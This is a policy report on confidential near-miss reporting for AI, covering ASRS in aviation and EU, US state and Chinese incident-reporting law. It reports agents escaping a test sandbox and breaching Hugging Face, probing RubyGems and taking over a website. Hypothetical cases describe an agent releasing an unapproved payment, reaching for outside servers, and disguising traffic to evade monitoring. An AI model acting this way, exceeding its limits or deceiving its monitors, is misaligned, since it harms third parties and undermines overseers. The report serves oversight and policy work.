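# Confidential near-miss reporting for AI: who would run it, who would be protected, and whether rivals would share

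## Near misses and aviation's confidential reporting system

A near miss is an event that could have become an accident but did not, because of luck or because a safeguard worked. In confidential near-miss reporting, the people involved report these events under their own names to a custodian, which holds the reports and keeps the names from everyone else. Reporters also get some promise of protection from punishment. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has been a national system of this kind in the United States since 1976. NASA runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation.

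Artificial intelligence has no reporting system with a comparable record. Laws in the European Union and some US states require companies to report certain serious events, and several groups have proposed a system closer to ASRS that would also collect reports of near misses. The proposals differ over who should hold the reports and what protection reporters should get, and it is unclear whether competing developers would share reports at all. Many of these proposals draw on ASRS, so how it works and what it has never been able to do are relevant to assessing them.

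### The terms, with one example

Suppose a company lets an AI agent (a model that can act through software as well as answer questions) prepare payments to its suppliers. Company policy requires a clerk to approve each payment before it goes out.

A *hazard* is a condition that could lead to harm, even if it never does. Here the hazard is that the agent's login at the bank can release payments as well as draft them. A *precursor* is an event or condition that tends to come before a given kind of accident. The logs show that on days when the clerk is slow, the agent opens the release function and then backs out. A *near miss* is an event that could have become an incident but did not. One evening the agent releases $80,000 to a supplier whom the company has already paid, and the bank's check for duplicate payments holds the transfer until the clerk cancels it in the morning. An *incident*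 is an event in which an AI system causes harm or crosses a limit on what it may do. Without the bank's check, the duplicate payment would have been an incident because the company would have lost the money. A near miss is also a kind of precursor, since it is a sign that a later payment could be lost.

The payment that the bank held is hard to classify. Nobody lost money, but the agent had already broken the rule about approval. It is a near miss under a law that counts only harm, but probably an incident under the US government's newest definition.

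That definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, voluntary guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued in October 2026 for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guidance refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI, which is the present US administration's term for AI of any capability. In an "SI control incident", an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions that compromise explicit or implicit policies, controls, or security measures" which its operator imposed to define the task or to keep humans in oversight. An incident can qualify without affecting anyone outside the company. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions as an example, but they exclude cases where an attacker steered the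 agent, for instance by planting commands in text that it reads, because they count such actions as instructed.

An "SI control near-miss" is an occurrence that did not result in a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Under this definition, the evening payment is an incident if $80,000 counts as significant. The near misses are the earlier days when the agent opened the release function and backed out. A reporting system based on the agencies' definition would collect different events from one based on harm, and would collect them sooner.

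### Why close calls teach

The usual case for studying close calls starts from the limits of accident investigation, which William Reynard, a longtime director of ASRS, described in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. Accidents are rare, so investigators have few cases to compare. Pilots often do not survive, and those who do may face ruinous lawsuits if they admit a mistake. Investigators can therefore generally establish what happened but are much less good at establishing why.

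Close calls avoid or reduce these drawbacks. They happen often, the crew is alive to explain them, and there is usually no damage to sue over. In its first nineteen years, ASRS received more than 297,000 reports. Reynard found that over 70 percent of them involved human error, which the reporters mostly admitted with some frankness.

A close call also shows what prevented an accident. For each event they study, ASRS analysts record "recovery" factors, the reasons it ended as an incident and not an accident. Linda Connell, who directed ASRS until early 2018, explained in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that the reports also reveal strengths, because analysts can see how people notice a problem and get out of it. In the payment example, the company learns that its approval rule failed and that the bank's duplicate check, which it may never have thought of as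 a safety measure, caught the error. If the bank then proposed to drop the check, the company would know to object.

Learning from near misses assumes that they have much the same causes as fatal accidents. This will not always be true, but it was almost exactly true in the case that led to ASRS.

### The crash, the earlier crew and the FAA's first attempt

On 1 December 1974 TWA Flight 514, a Boeing 727 bound for Washington from Indianapolis, diverted to Dulles airport because of crosswinds. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was more than 40 miles from the airport. The crew thought this allowed them to descend at once to 1,800 feet, which was safe only closer to the airport. The captain noticed that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for the stretch ahead and discussed it with his crew, but again decided that the clearance allowed 1,800. The aircraft struck a Virginia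 mountain about 25 miles from the airport. All 85 passengers and seven crew members died, according to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air accidents, traced the descent to an approach clearance that the captain and the controllers had unknowingly understood differently. The captain believed that if a controller had him on radar and cleared him for an approach without an altitude limit, it was safe to descend. The controllers thought the crew was doing its own navigation and was responsible for staying clear of the ground.

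The investigators also learned that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* says the pilots discovered the error only after landing. They reported it through an internal programme United had recently set up for anonymous reports, and United warned its own flight crews. TWA's pilots never saw the warning. The NTSB praised the programme but called it "most unfortunate" that nobody had investigated the event and spread the warning more widely.

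People outside United, including the FAA, learned of the event, according to NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996). The NTSB recorded that the US Air Force and TWA itself had both told the FAA that pilots could misread "cleared for the approach", and it rejected the testimony of FAA witnesses who said they knew of no such problem. Connell says in *Secret is safe*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), that the FAA "didn't know what to do with the information". Several organizations therefore knew of the problem, including the airline that lost the aircraft, but nobody had the job of taking in reports like United's and turning them into a specific warning for every pilot flying into Dulles.

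The FAA moved quickly to fill the gap by collecting reports itself. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, an FAA circular of 9 May 1975, let pilots, controllers and anyone else send reports to an office at the agency's Washington headquarters. The terms were in some respects more generous than today's. If anyone involved in a violation reported it within five calendar days, the FAA would waive discipline against everybody involved, except in cases of reckless operation, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, crimes and accidents. The circular set no limit on repeat use. Its weak point was confidentiality. The FAA promised to protect names only on written request and only as far as the law allowed. The form had a box for making this request just above the space for a name and signature.

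Hardly anyone seems to have trusted the FAA's programme. According to AOPA, it had received no reports after six months. The pilots' union, the Air Line Pilots Association, told the FAA that someone else would have to receive the reports, and suggested NASA. Reynard described the problem more mildly, as "misgivings" about giving sensitive information to the body that enforces the rules. On 15 August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement with NASA under which the FAA would pay for the system and grant the immunity, and NASA would run it. NASA could not fine pilots or suspend their licences, and it wanted the data for its own research on human error.

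ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. In its first quarter it received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alert bulletins, according to its first quarterly report, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The FAA's earlier program had received no reports, according to a retrospective account, even though it offered a broad waiver from the start. This is good evidence that the choice of custodian matters, but it is a single before-and-after comparison. The FAA's forms were not available until late May 1975, and the handover agreement followed within three months, while NASA had most of a year to involve unions and industry groups in the design before ASRS opened.

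### What happens to a report

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina recalled flying privately in California and passing through a corner of Class B airspace, the zone around a major airport that a pilot may enter only with a controller's explicit clearance. Another radio call had drowned out the part of the message that distinguished "you are cleared" from "remain clear", so he thought he could enter when the controller had told him to stay out. The mistake had no consequences, and he reported it to NASA.

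A pilot who reports a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) submits a form online or by post. The pilot's name and contact details go on an identification strip at the top, with a description of what happened, in ordinary prose, below it. ASRS stamps each report with the date of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Most analysts are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics.

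Staff first check each report for anything outside the system's protection. They send reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA. Both kinds keep the reporter's name, and staff tell the reporter where the report went and why. Analysts then decide how urgent each remaining report is, combine reports of the same event, and choose which ones to study more closely.

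An analyst may then telephone the reporter. In a case like Accascina's, the analyst could usefully ask which words he heard and how crowded the frequency was. The call has to come before NASA returns the identification strip to the reporter as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy, so nobody at ASRS can find the reporter afterward.

Analysts also remove names, companies, aircraft numbers and anything else that might identify someone. They replace the airport with "ZZZ", and the published record gives only the month and the six-hour period of the event. Analysts add codes for what went wrong and what corrected it, a second reader checks the coding, and the finished record goes into a public database. ASRS then destroys the original report. AOPA says about 7 percent of reports reach the online database. For the rest, ASRS keeps only a broad classification.

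If a report describes a danger that someone could remove, ASRS alerts whoever has the authority to act. It sends the alert before the rest of the process is finished and never identifies the reporter. ASRS issues alert bulletins for urgent matters and "For Your Information" notices for lesser ones, and discusses some of both with the FAA in a monthly call. After a 2023 notice that two FAA charts showed a holding pattern near Chicago running in different directions, the FAA promised a correction by October. Another notice led Los Angeles airport to repaint and enlarge a marking that pilots could miss in bad weather. ASRS cannot order such changes and "acts through, and with the cooperation of, others", according to NASA's *Program Outputs*.

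Many reports, such as those of garbled radio calls, describe problems that repainting a sign or correcting a chart wouldn't fix. Other pilots can still learn from them through CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin of report excerpts that ASRS has published since 1979. The bulletin also gives people a reason to keep reporting. Reynard thought few things were more frustrating than volunteering information to a government that had asked for it and hearing nothing back. The staff used to return each identification strip with a letter of thanks, a copy of CALLBACK and two blank forms.

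### What the immunity covers

Accascina had broken a rule, and by filing promptly he gained what he called limited immunity. This consists of two separate protections.

One protection covers the report itself. Under a federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, the FAA may not use a report made to NASA under the programme, or anything derived from it, in an enforcement action. The only exceptions are information about accidents and criminal offences. Lawyers call this use immunity. The FAA can still act on what it learns from other sources. If the controller who saw Accascina's aircraft cross the line had reported him, the FAA could have opened a case on that evidence.

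The other protection, transactional immunity, then comes into play. It limits the punishment however the FAA found out. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the current version of the circular, provides that the agency will impose neither a civil penalty nor a suspension of the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime and no accident, and it did not lead to an FAA action that revealed a lack of qualification or competency.
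- In the five years before the event, no FAA enforcement action had found the person in violation of the aviation statute or regulations.
- The person can prove that a written report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The returned identification strip supplies the proof for the last of these. Air traffic controllers come under a separate programme.

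The FAA waives the penalty, but it can still find that the pilot committed a violation. A pilot may file any number of reports without using up the protection. But a finding of violation in an enforcement action, even without a penalty, counts under the five-year condition, so the pilot could not claim a waiver for another violation within the next five years.

The word "inadvertent" also covers less than it appears to. Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law firm's commentary, describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that an airman's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, and the airman lost the waiver. A pilot cannot be sure when filing that the waiver will apply, but the bar on using the report holds either way, provided there was no accident or crime.

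The waiver was broader from April 1976 until July 1979, when the FAA narrowed it after a long dispute over whether reporters should escape punishment at all. Reynard thought the change had probably saved the system, because a regulator that also has to enforce its rules would eventually have withdrawn both the broad waiver and the programme. He wrote that a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but that "use immunity is essential".

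It is hard to tell how much the waiver motivates people to report. AOPA calls it a myth that most people file for the immunity, citing the roughly 42 percent of reports that involve no infraction. Many people do report with nothing to gain, but those who filed the other 58 percent may have had something to gain, and the figure does not show how many of them would have reported anyway.

### How many reports, and what they cannot show

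ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has taken in over 2.3 million since 1976, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). At the start it received about 400 a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, a little below the recent average. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, and flight attendants 1,302, while controllers, mechanics and dispatchers each sent fewer than 300. NASA has told the federal officials who review its paperwork that the reporters are individuals, not businesses. However, companies that collect their own safety reports can send copies to ASRS electronically.

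ASRS issued 36 alerts in February 2026 and has issued more than 8,150 in all, about one for every 280 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert may still be useful. Reynard admitted that the staff could not define a trivial report, because several that looked trivial on their own could together point to a real fault.

These totals are not a reliable measure of how often incidents happen, because reporting is voluntary. The number of reports on a subject also depends on how many people know about ASRS and choose to write to it. NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026), a set of drone reports, opens with a warning to this effect. ASRS receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude. That could be more than half of all such events or a tiny fraction, and NASA does not know which. If one region reports more near-collisions than another,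 its pilots may just be more willing to report them. A rising count may mean that flying has become more dangerous, that there is more of it, or that more people trust the system. Annual reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, probably because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet.

NASA says the number of reports is a minimum, so if 881 people report a certain deviation, at least 881 took place. This holds only if the reports are accurate, which nobody verifies. Analysts may ask the reporter for more detail, but they may not contact the airline or the other pilot to compare accounts. Once they return the identification strip, they can no longer contact the reporter either. In the drone reports, one pilot described a near-collision with either a drone or a kite. NASA considers voluntary reports of limited use for statistics and most valuable for their narratives, which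 explain what happened and why.

Reynard acknowledged that no one can document an accident that did not happen, but he thought it reasonable to assert that ASRS had saved lives. NASA says much the same in its anniversary issue. The evidence of the system's effect is a list of changes its reports contributed to, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activity during critical phases of flight, and a change in what controllers say. According to AOPA, ASRS reports helped show why a controller should give a pilot an altitude to maintain before saying "cleared for the approach".

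## What EU and US state law already requires

ASRS relies on voluntary reports from individuals. The AI laws now in force instead require companies to report a short list of events, most of which involve harm that has already happened. Companies that fail to report can be fined. The two most important laws at present are the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found no US federal law that clearly requires a company to report that its agents have escaped its control.

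### The EU's definition of a serious incident

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
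- serious harm to property or the environment

Each of these is something that has already gone wrong, so a near miss does not qualify, however narrow the escape.

The threshold is higher for some outcomes than for others. A power cut that engineers reverse within hours may not count, because the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A recruitment tool that unlawfully screens out older applicants may count even though nobody is physically harmed. The word "indirectly" covers cases where a person acts on the system's output, such as a doctor who relies on a wrong reading of a scan. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry has complained about the confusion.

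The definition refers to AI systems, but one of the two reporting duties that use it concerns models, which are components of systems. This mismatch matters less for agents because both sets of rules can apply to them. The European Commission has explained that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and will usually also count as an AI system.

### High-risk systems

The AI Act classes as "high-risk" many systems used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment and law enforcement, and AI inside regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. *Article 73*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider of such a system (broadly, the company that puts it on the market) to report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened.

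The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its system caused it, or that this is reasonably likely. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or the deployer becomes aware of the incident, with shorter limits for deaths and for damage to infrastructure. A provider that does not yet have all the facts may send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the causes.

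One aim of this duty, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), is an early warning system that lets authorities spot harmful patterns. Several similar injuries might alert an authority before many more occur, but it will not hear about cases where a safeguard prevented an injury. Those cases are likely to be more numerous and may come first.

Few companies are likely to report under Article 73 for some time. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards that providers need were late. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, the amendment delays the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses, to 2 December 2027, and by 12 months for Annex I products, to 2 August 2028. Article 73 is in a different chapter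 from the main high-risk duties, so it is debatable whether the amendment postpones it too. This may not matter much in practice, because the article binds only providers of high-risk systems.

The Omnibus also changed who receives some of the reports. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the provider of a high-risk system must report directly to the AI Office, not to a national authority, where the Office has exclusive competence over that system. The AI Office, a Commission body, already supervises general-purpose models, so a company that builds products on its own model may report on both the model and the products to the same office.

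### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies like OpenAI and Anthropic to track and document serious incidents, and to report the relevant information and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". It covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable ones. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover.

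The Act doesn't specify how much delay is undue. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) supplies deadlines, which largely follow those of Article 73:

| Event | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code of Practice (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
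| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, which may be well after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The company's first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. The company must send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days after that.

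Signing the Code is optional. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may show by other means that it complies with the Act. OpenAI is among the signatories.

The five-day deadline for cybersecurity breaches has a weaker legal basis than the other deadlines. It covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), including cases where a model copies itself out. But a breach is not one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). The Commission has said in guidelines that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though Fischer and Presta note that the guidelines are not binding. Under the Code, the Act's definitions also prevail where the two conflict. A company could therefore argue that a breach with no serious harm to people, property or infrastructure is not a serious incident, and that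 the five-day deadline never applied.

### Where near misses count in the Code

The AI Act does not mention near misses, but the Code defines one as "a situation in which a serious incident could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories have to take near misses into account at four points.

When a company lists the risks its model might pose, it must consider information about near misses involving that model or similar ones. It must also reassess its whole safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks have become unacceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating its Model Report, the document that sets out a model's risks and safeguards for the AI Office, according to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026). When the company reports a serious incident, it must include any patterns from its monitoring that are plausibly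 connected to the incident, and the Code gives data on near misses as an example.

None of this requires a company to report a near miss in its own right, though some information will still reach the AI Office indirectly. If a near miss leads a company to rewrite its safety framework, it must send the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of its approval, with a log explaining what changed and why. If near misses preceded a serious incident, the company can leave them out of its first report on the incident but should include them in the final one. In the payment example, the Office might learn of the evenings when the agent opened the release function and backed out, but only after a later payment had caused serious harm.

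A recital in the Code acknowledges that the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident, and concludes that companies need to keep records beforehand. But the Code leaves those records with the company, so a second developer with the same weakness would not see them.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It followed an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom had requested, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), which recommended a system for reporting adverse events, mainly so that officials could learn what harm AI does once people are using it. The statute applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it also covers models that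 a company uses only internally. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- **Theft of or tampering with model weights.** Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results.
- **Catastrophe.** Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised. The statute defines such a risk by the prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack.
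- **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception.** A frontier model deceives the company that developed it in order to get round that company's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, theft of model weights and loss of control count as incidents only if somebody is hurt. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the most capable model in California but had not yet used them, the developer would not have to file an incident report. The catastrophe category also requires harm, though property damage alone can be enough. Deception is the only category that requires no harm, so it is the closest thing in the statute to a duty to report near misses. It is too narrow to cover a model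 that openly ignored its restrictions, or one that deceived a customer but left its developer's controls alone.

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet one of the four descriptions, so it does not create a separate duty to report close calls.

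The report can be very short, but it must give the date, why the event qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents through the same system. The Office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public. From 1 January 2027, it must also produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because the reporting threshold is so high, there may be very few incidents to include.

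California also requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to regularly send the Office summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A company could mention a near miss in a summary if it considered the event relevant, but the statute does not require it to describe individual events.

### New York, Illinois and China

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident the same way California does, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The main difference is that both give developers a shorter reporting deadline, 72 hours. The state learns about qualifying incidents sooner, but developers don't have to report any additional kinds of incident.

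New York nearly adopted a wider reporting duty. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have covered a model acting autonomously when no user had asked it to, and a critical failure of a model's controls. Either event would have counted even if nobody was hurt, provided it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it into line with California's law.

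China covers incidents involving AI mainly through its general cybersecurity rules. Under measures that took effect in November 2025, network operators must report incidents that the authorities grade as "relatively major" or worse, usually within four hours, or within one hour for critical infrastructure. The grade depends largely on the damage done, such as how many people's personal data leaked. Separate rules require providers of generative AI services to deal with any illegal content they discover and inform the authorities. A failed attack would not normally trigger either duty.

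Most other countries seem to have less. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment combines the two in one indicator, so the share with a working system for near misses alone could be much smaller.

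### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some of the safeguards used in its public products and ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to get information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said they were its own.

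This was plainly an incident in the ordinary sense, since the agents crossed a limit OpenAI had set for them and another company suffered a breach. It is much less clear whether any law required OpenAI to report it.

In California, only the deception limb could apply, since nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic. Arnold and Llerena went through its elements a few days after OpenAI's disclosure:

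- *Did the models deceive OpenAI?* Perhaps, since they got round its restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information. But they may simply have used every means available, and the public accounts did not show whether they had tried to hide it.
- *Did it happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour?* Arguably yes. OpenAI was running an evaluation, but it was meant to measure hacking skill on a set task and not to provoke an attack on a real company.
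- *Did it demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because there were no injuries and little financial damage, a long way from 50 casualties or $1 billion.

The last of these could reasonably be decided differently. The statute's test is the risk that an event reveals, and agents escaping a closed environment and attacking a real company without instructions might be good evidence of such a risk. But California officials said the break-in fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no escape by AI agents had yet clearly met it.

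Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company must determine whether its model was deceptive and how much the risk has grown to know whether it owes a report, but it may not be able to determine either until someone has investigated. They would base the duty to report on how much an event could teach the government or the public about the risks. The New York and Illinois statutes were not yet in force in July, but they share California's definition and would have raised the same difficulties, with less time to resolve them.

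In the EU, Article 73 did not apply because the agents were not a high-risk system on the market. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the break-in under the rules for general-purpose models. Lawyers disagree about whether it had to, and their disagreement involves two separate issues.

One question is whether the break-in was serious enough to be reportable. Fischer and Presta think it arguably was not, since it led to no death or injury, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no breach of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. They link to a Lawfare article in support, but its summary takes a different position. Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Commission's guidelines and the Code's five-day deadline support treating a serious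 cyberattack as reportable. The wording of Article 3(49) supports Fischer and Presta's narrower reading, unless the damage to Hugging Face counts as serious harm to property.

The other disagreement is over testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, argued that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to these activities, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a developer has put an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test. An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could do so once an escaped model affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. Both views appear in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article.

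Scannell's reading of the exemption is more natural. The Commission can argue that Article 55 also requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that stem from a model's development, and that it would be odd if this duty lapsed when such a risk materialized. OpenAI is also in a weaker position than a company that never signed the Code, because signatories commit to reporting serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which the Code says includes development before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act, and no court has ruled on the point.

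The AI Office followed up on OpenAI's notification by sending requests for information about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced the requests on 14 October without naming the recipients. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified them as OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests are not findings that either company broke the law, but they show that the AI Office can ask for more than a company chose to send. ASRS cannot do this once it has returned a reporter's identification strip.

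### RubyGems

In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that in May OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages, including by trying to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw.

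According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report about RubyGems. The AI Office knew of the event and was in contact with the company. OpenAI had also not reported an episode in which its agents took over a German-language website and used it as an improvised discussion forum. Hennis, writing ten days earlier, believed that OpenAI's one known filing concerned that website, but Euractiv treats the three events separately and says the filing was about Hugging Face. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the duty to report serious incidents fairly narrowly.

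That reading may be correct in law. If the attempt failed, as the researchers say, RubyGems was at most a near miss under the Code, and if OpenAI is right, it may not even have been that. But the company holds most of the evidence and also makes the first decision about how to classify the event. In this case, the AI Office could question OpenAI only because outsiders had noticed something and published it. They could notice it because the agents had left traces on someone else's system, and an agent that never gets out of the company's own network will leave no traces there.

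### An agent stopped by a firewall

Suppose a large California developer that has signed the EU Code uses an unreleased agent to find bugs in its own software. While looking for extra computing power, the agent tries to connect to another company's server. The developer's firewall blocks the connection, an engineer shuts the agent down a few minutes later, and the other company never learns of the attempt.

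The developer does not have to file an incident report with anyone in the EU. Nothing that happened meets the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49), so neither Article 73 nor Article 55 applies, whether or not the Act covers testing.

The Code might require some work inside the company, depending on whether the event was a near miss. An event is a near miss under the Code only if a serious incident could have followed. If the server had belonged to a hospital and controlled its equipment, the event would fairly clearly be a near miss. If it was an ordinary server, the likely result was a cyber break-in, and it is disputed whether a break-in counts as a serious incident. If the event was a near miss, the company must consider it when identifying its model's risks. If it suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable, the company must also reassess its framework, and the AI Office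 will learn of any resulting change.

SB 53 does not require a report either, because nobody was hurt and the agent did not try to mislead its developer. The answer might be different if the agent had disguised the connection as a routine software update so that the monitoring system would ignore it. That looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, and it would have happened during ordinary work, not in a test designed to provoke it. If the company also concluded that the episode demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, it would have 15 days to tell the Office of Emergency Services, even though the firewall held. From 2027, the deadline in New York and Illinois would be 72 hours. But a company that thought the risk had not materially increased could lawfully file nothing, and the state would have no report from which to check its reasoning.

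Under the US security agencies' voluntary October 2026 guidance, the blocked connection would count as a control near miss, and possibly a control incident, because the agent took an action that nobody had told it to take.

Deployers have even fewer duties. The firm in the payment example did not train the model, so neither Article 55 nor SB 53 applies to it, and software that pays suppliers is unlikely to count as high-risk under the AI Act. Even if the bank had let the duplicate $80,000 payment through, the firm would probably have had nothing to report under any of these laws. The model's developer might have had to consider whether the loss was serious harm to property, but only if the firm had told the developer about it.

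## The case for a confidential channel run by a neutral public body

A California developer whose firewall stops a runaway AI agent can legally keep the episode to itself. Several researchers and policy groups think the best way to learn about such events is to ask for reports and protect whoever sends them. The purest version of this view would send the reports to a public body that cannot punish the reporter and does not compete with the reporter's company.

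Supporters of a confidential channel argue that the details that make a report useful are hard to obtain by law. A law can compel a company to give the date of an event and a short description, but it is much harder to make an engineer admit that they misread an alert or gave an agent permissions it did not need. Kris Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *How to deal with an AI near-miss* (2023) that such details might go unreported without a guarantee of confidentiality.

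A regulator cannot easily give that guarantee, because it may have to act on what it learns. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* quotes the FAA as recognising that its "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting a reporting programme. A competitor running the channel could use a report to win customers. Accascina, the private pilot who reported his airspace mistake to NASA, wrote in CircleID that ASRS works because its custodian is public and has neither enforcement powers nor a commercial interest.

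These arguments rule out regulators and rivals, but not a university or a charity. A public body is preferable because a private one cannot stop a regulator from imposing a fine. Shrishak thought that privately run databases lacked the official backing needed to persuade operators to report their own near misses. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Robusto (2025) added that databases without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect incidents that the press has already covered. They will rarely include a near miss that nobody outside the company saw.

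### Two early versions

Shrishak proposed a public database of AI incidents and near misses, to which developers and users of AI systems would contribute voluntarily. A trusted third party would maintain it and remove anything that identified the reporter. Reporters would get limited immunity from fines in return. If a serious incident happened later, regulators would also take the earlier report into account.

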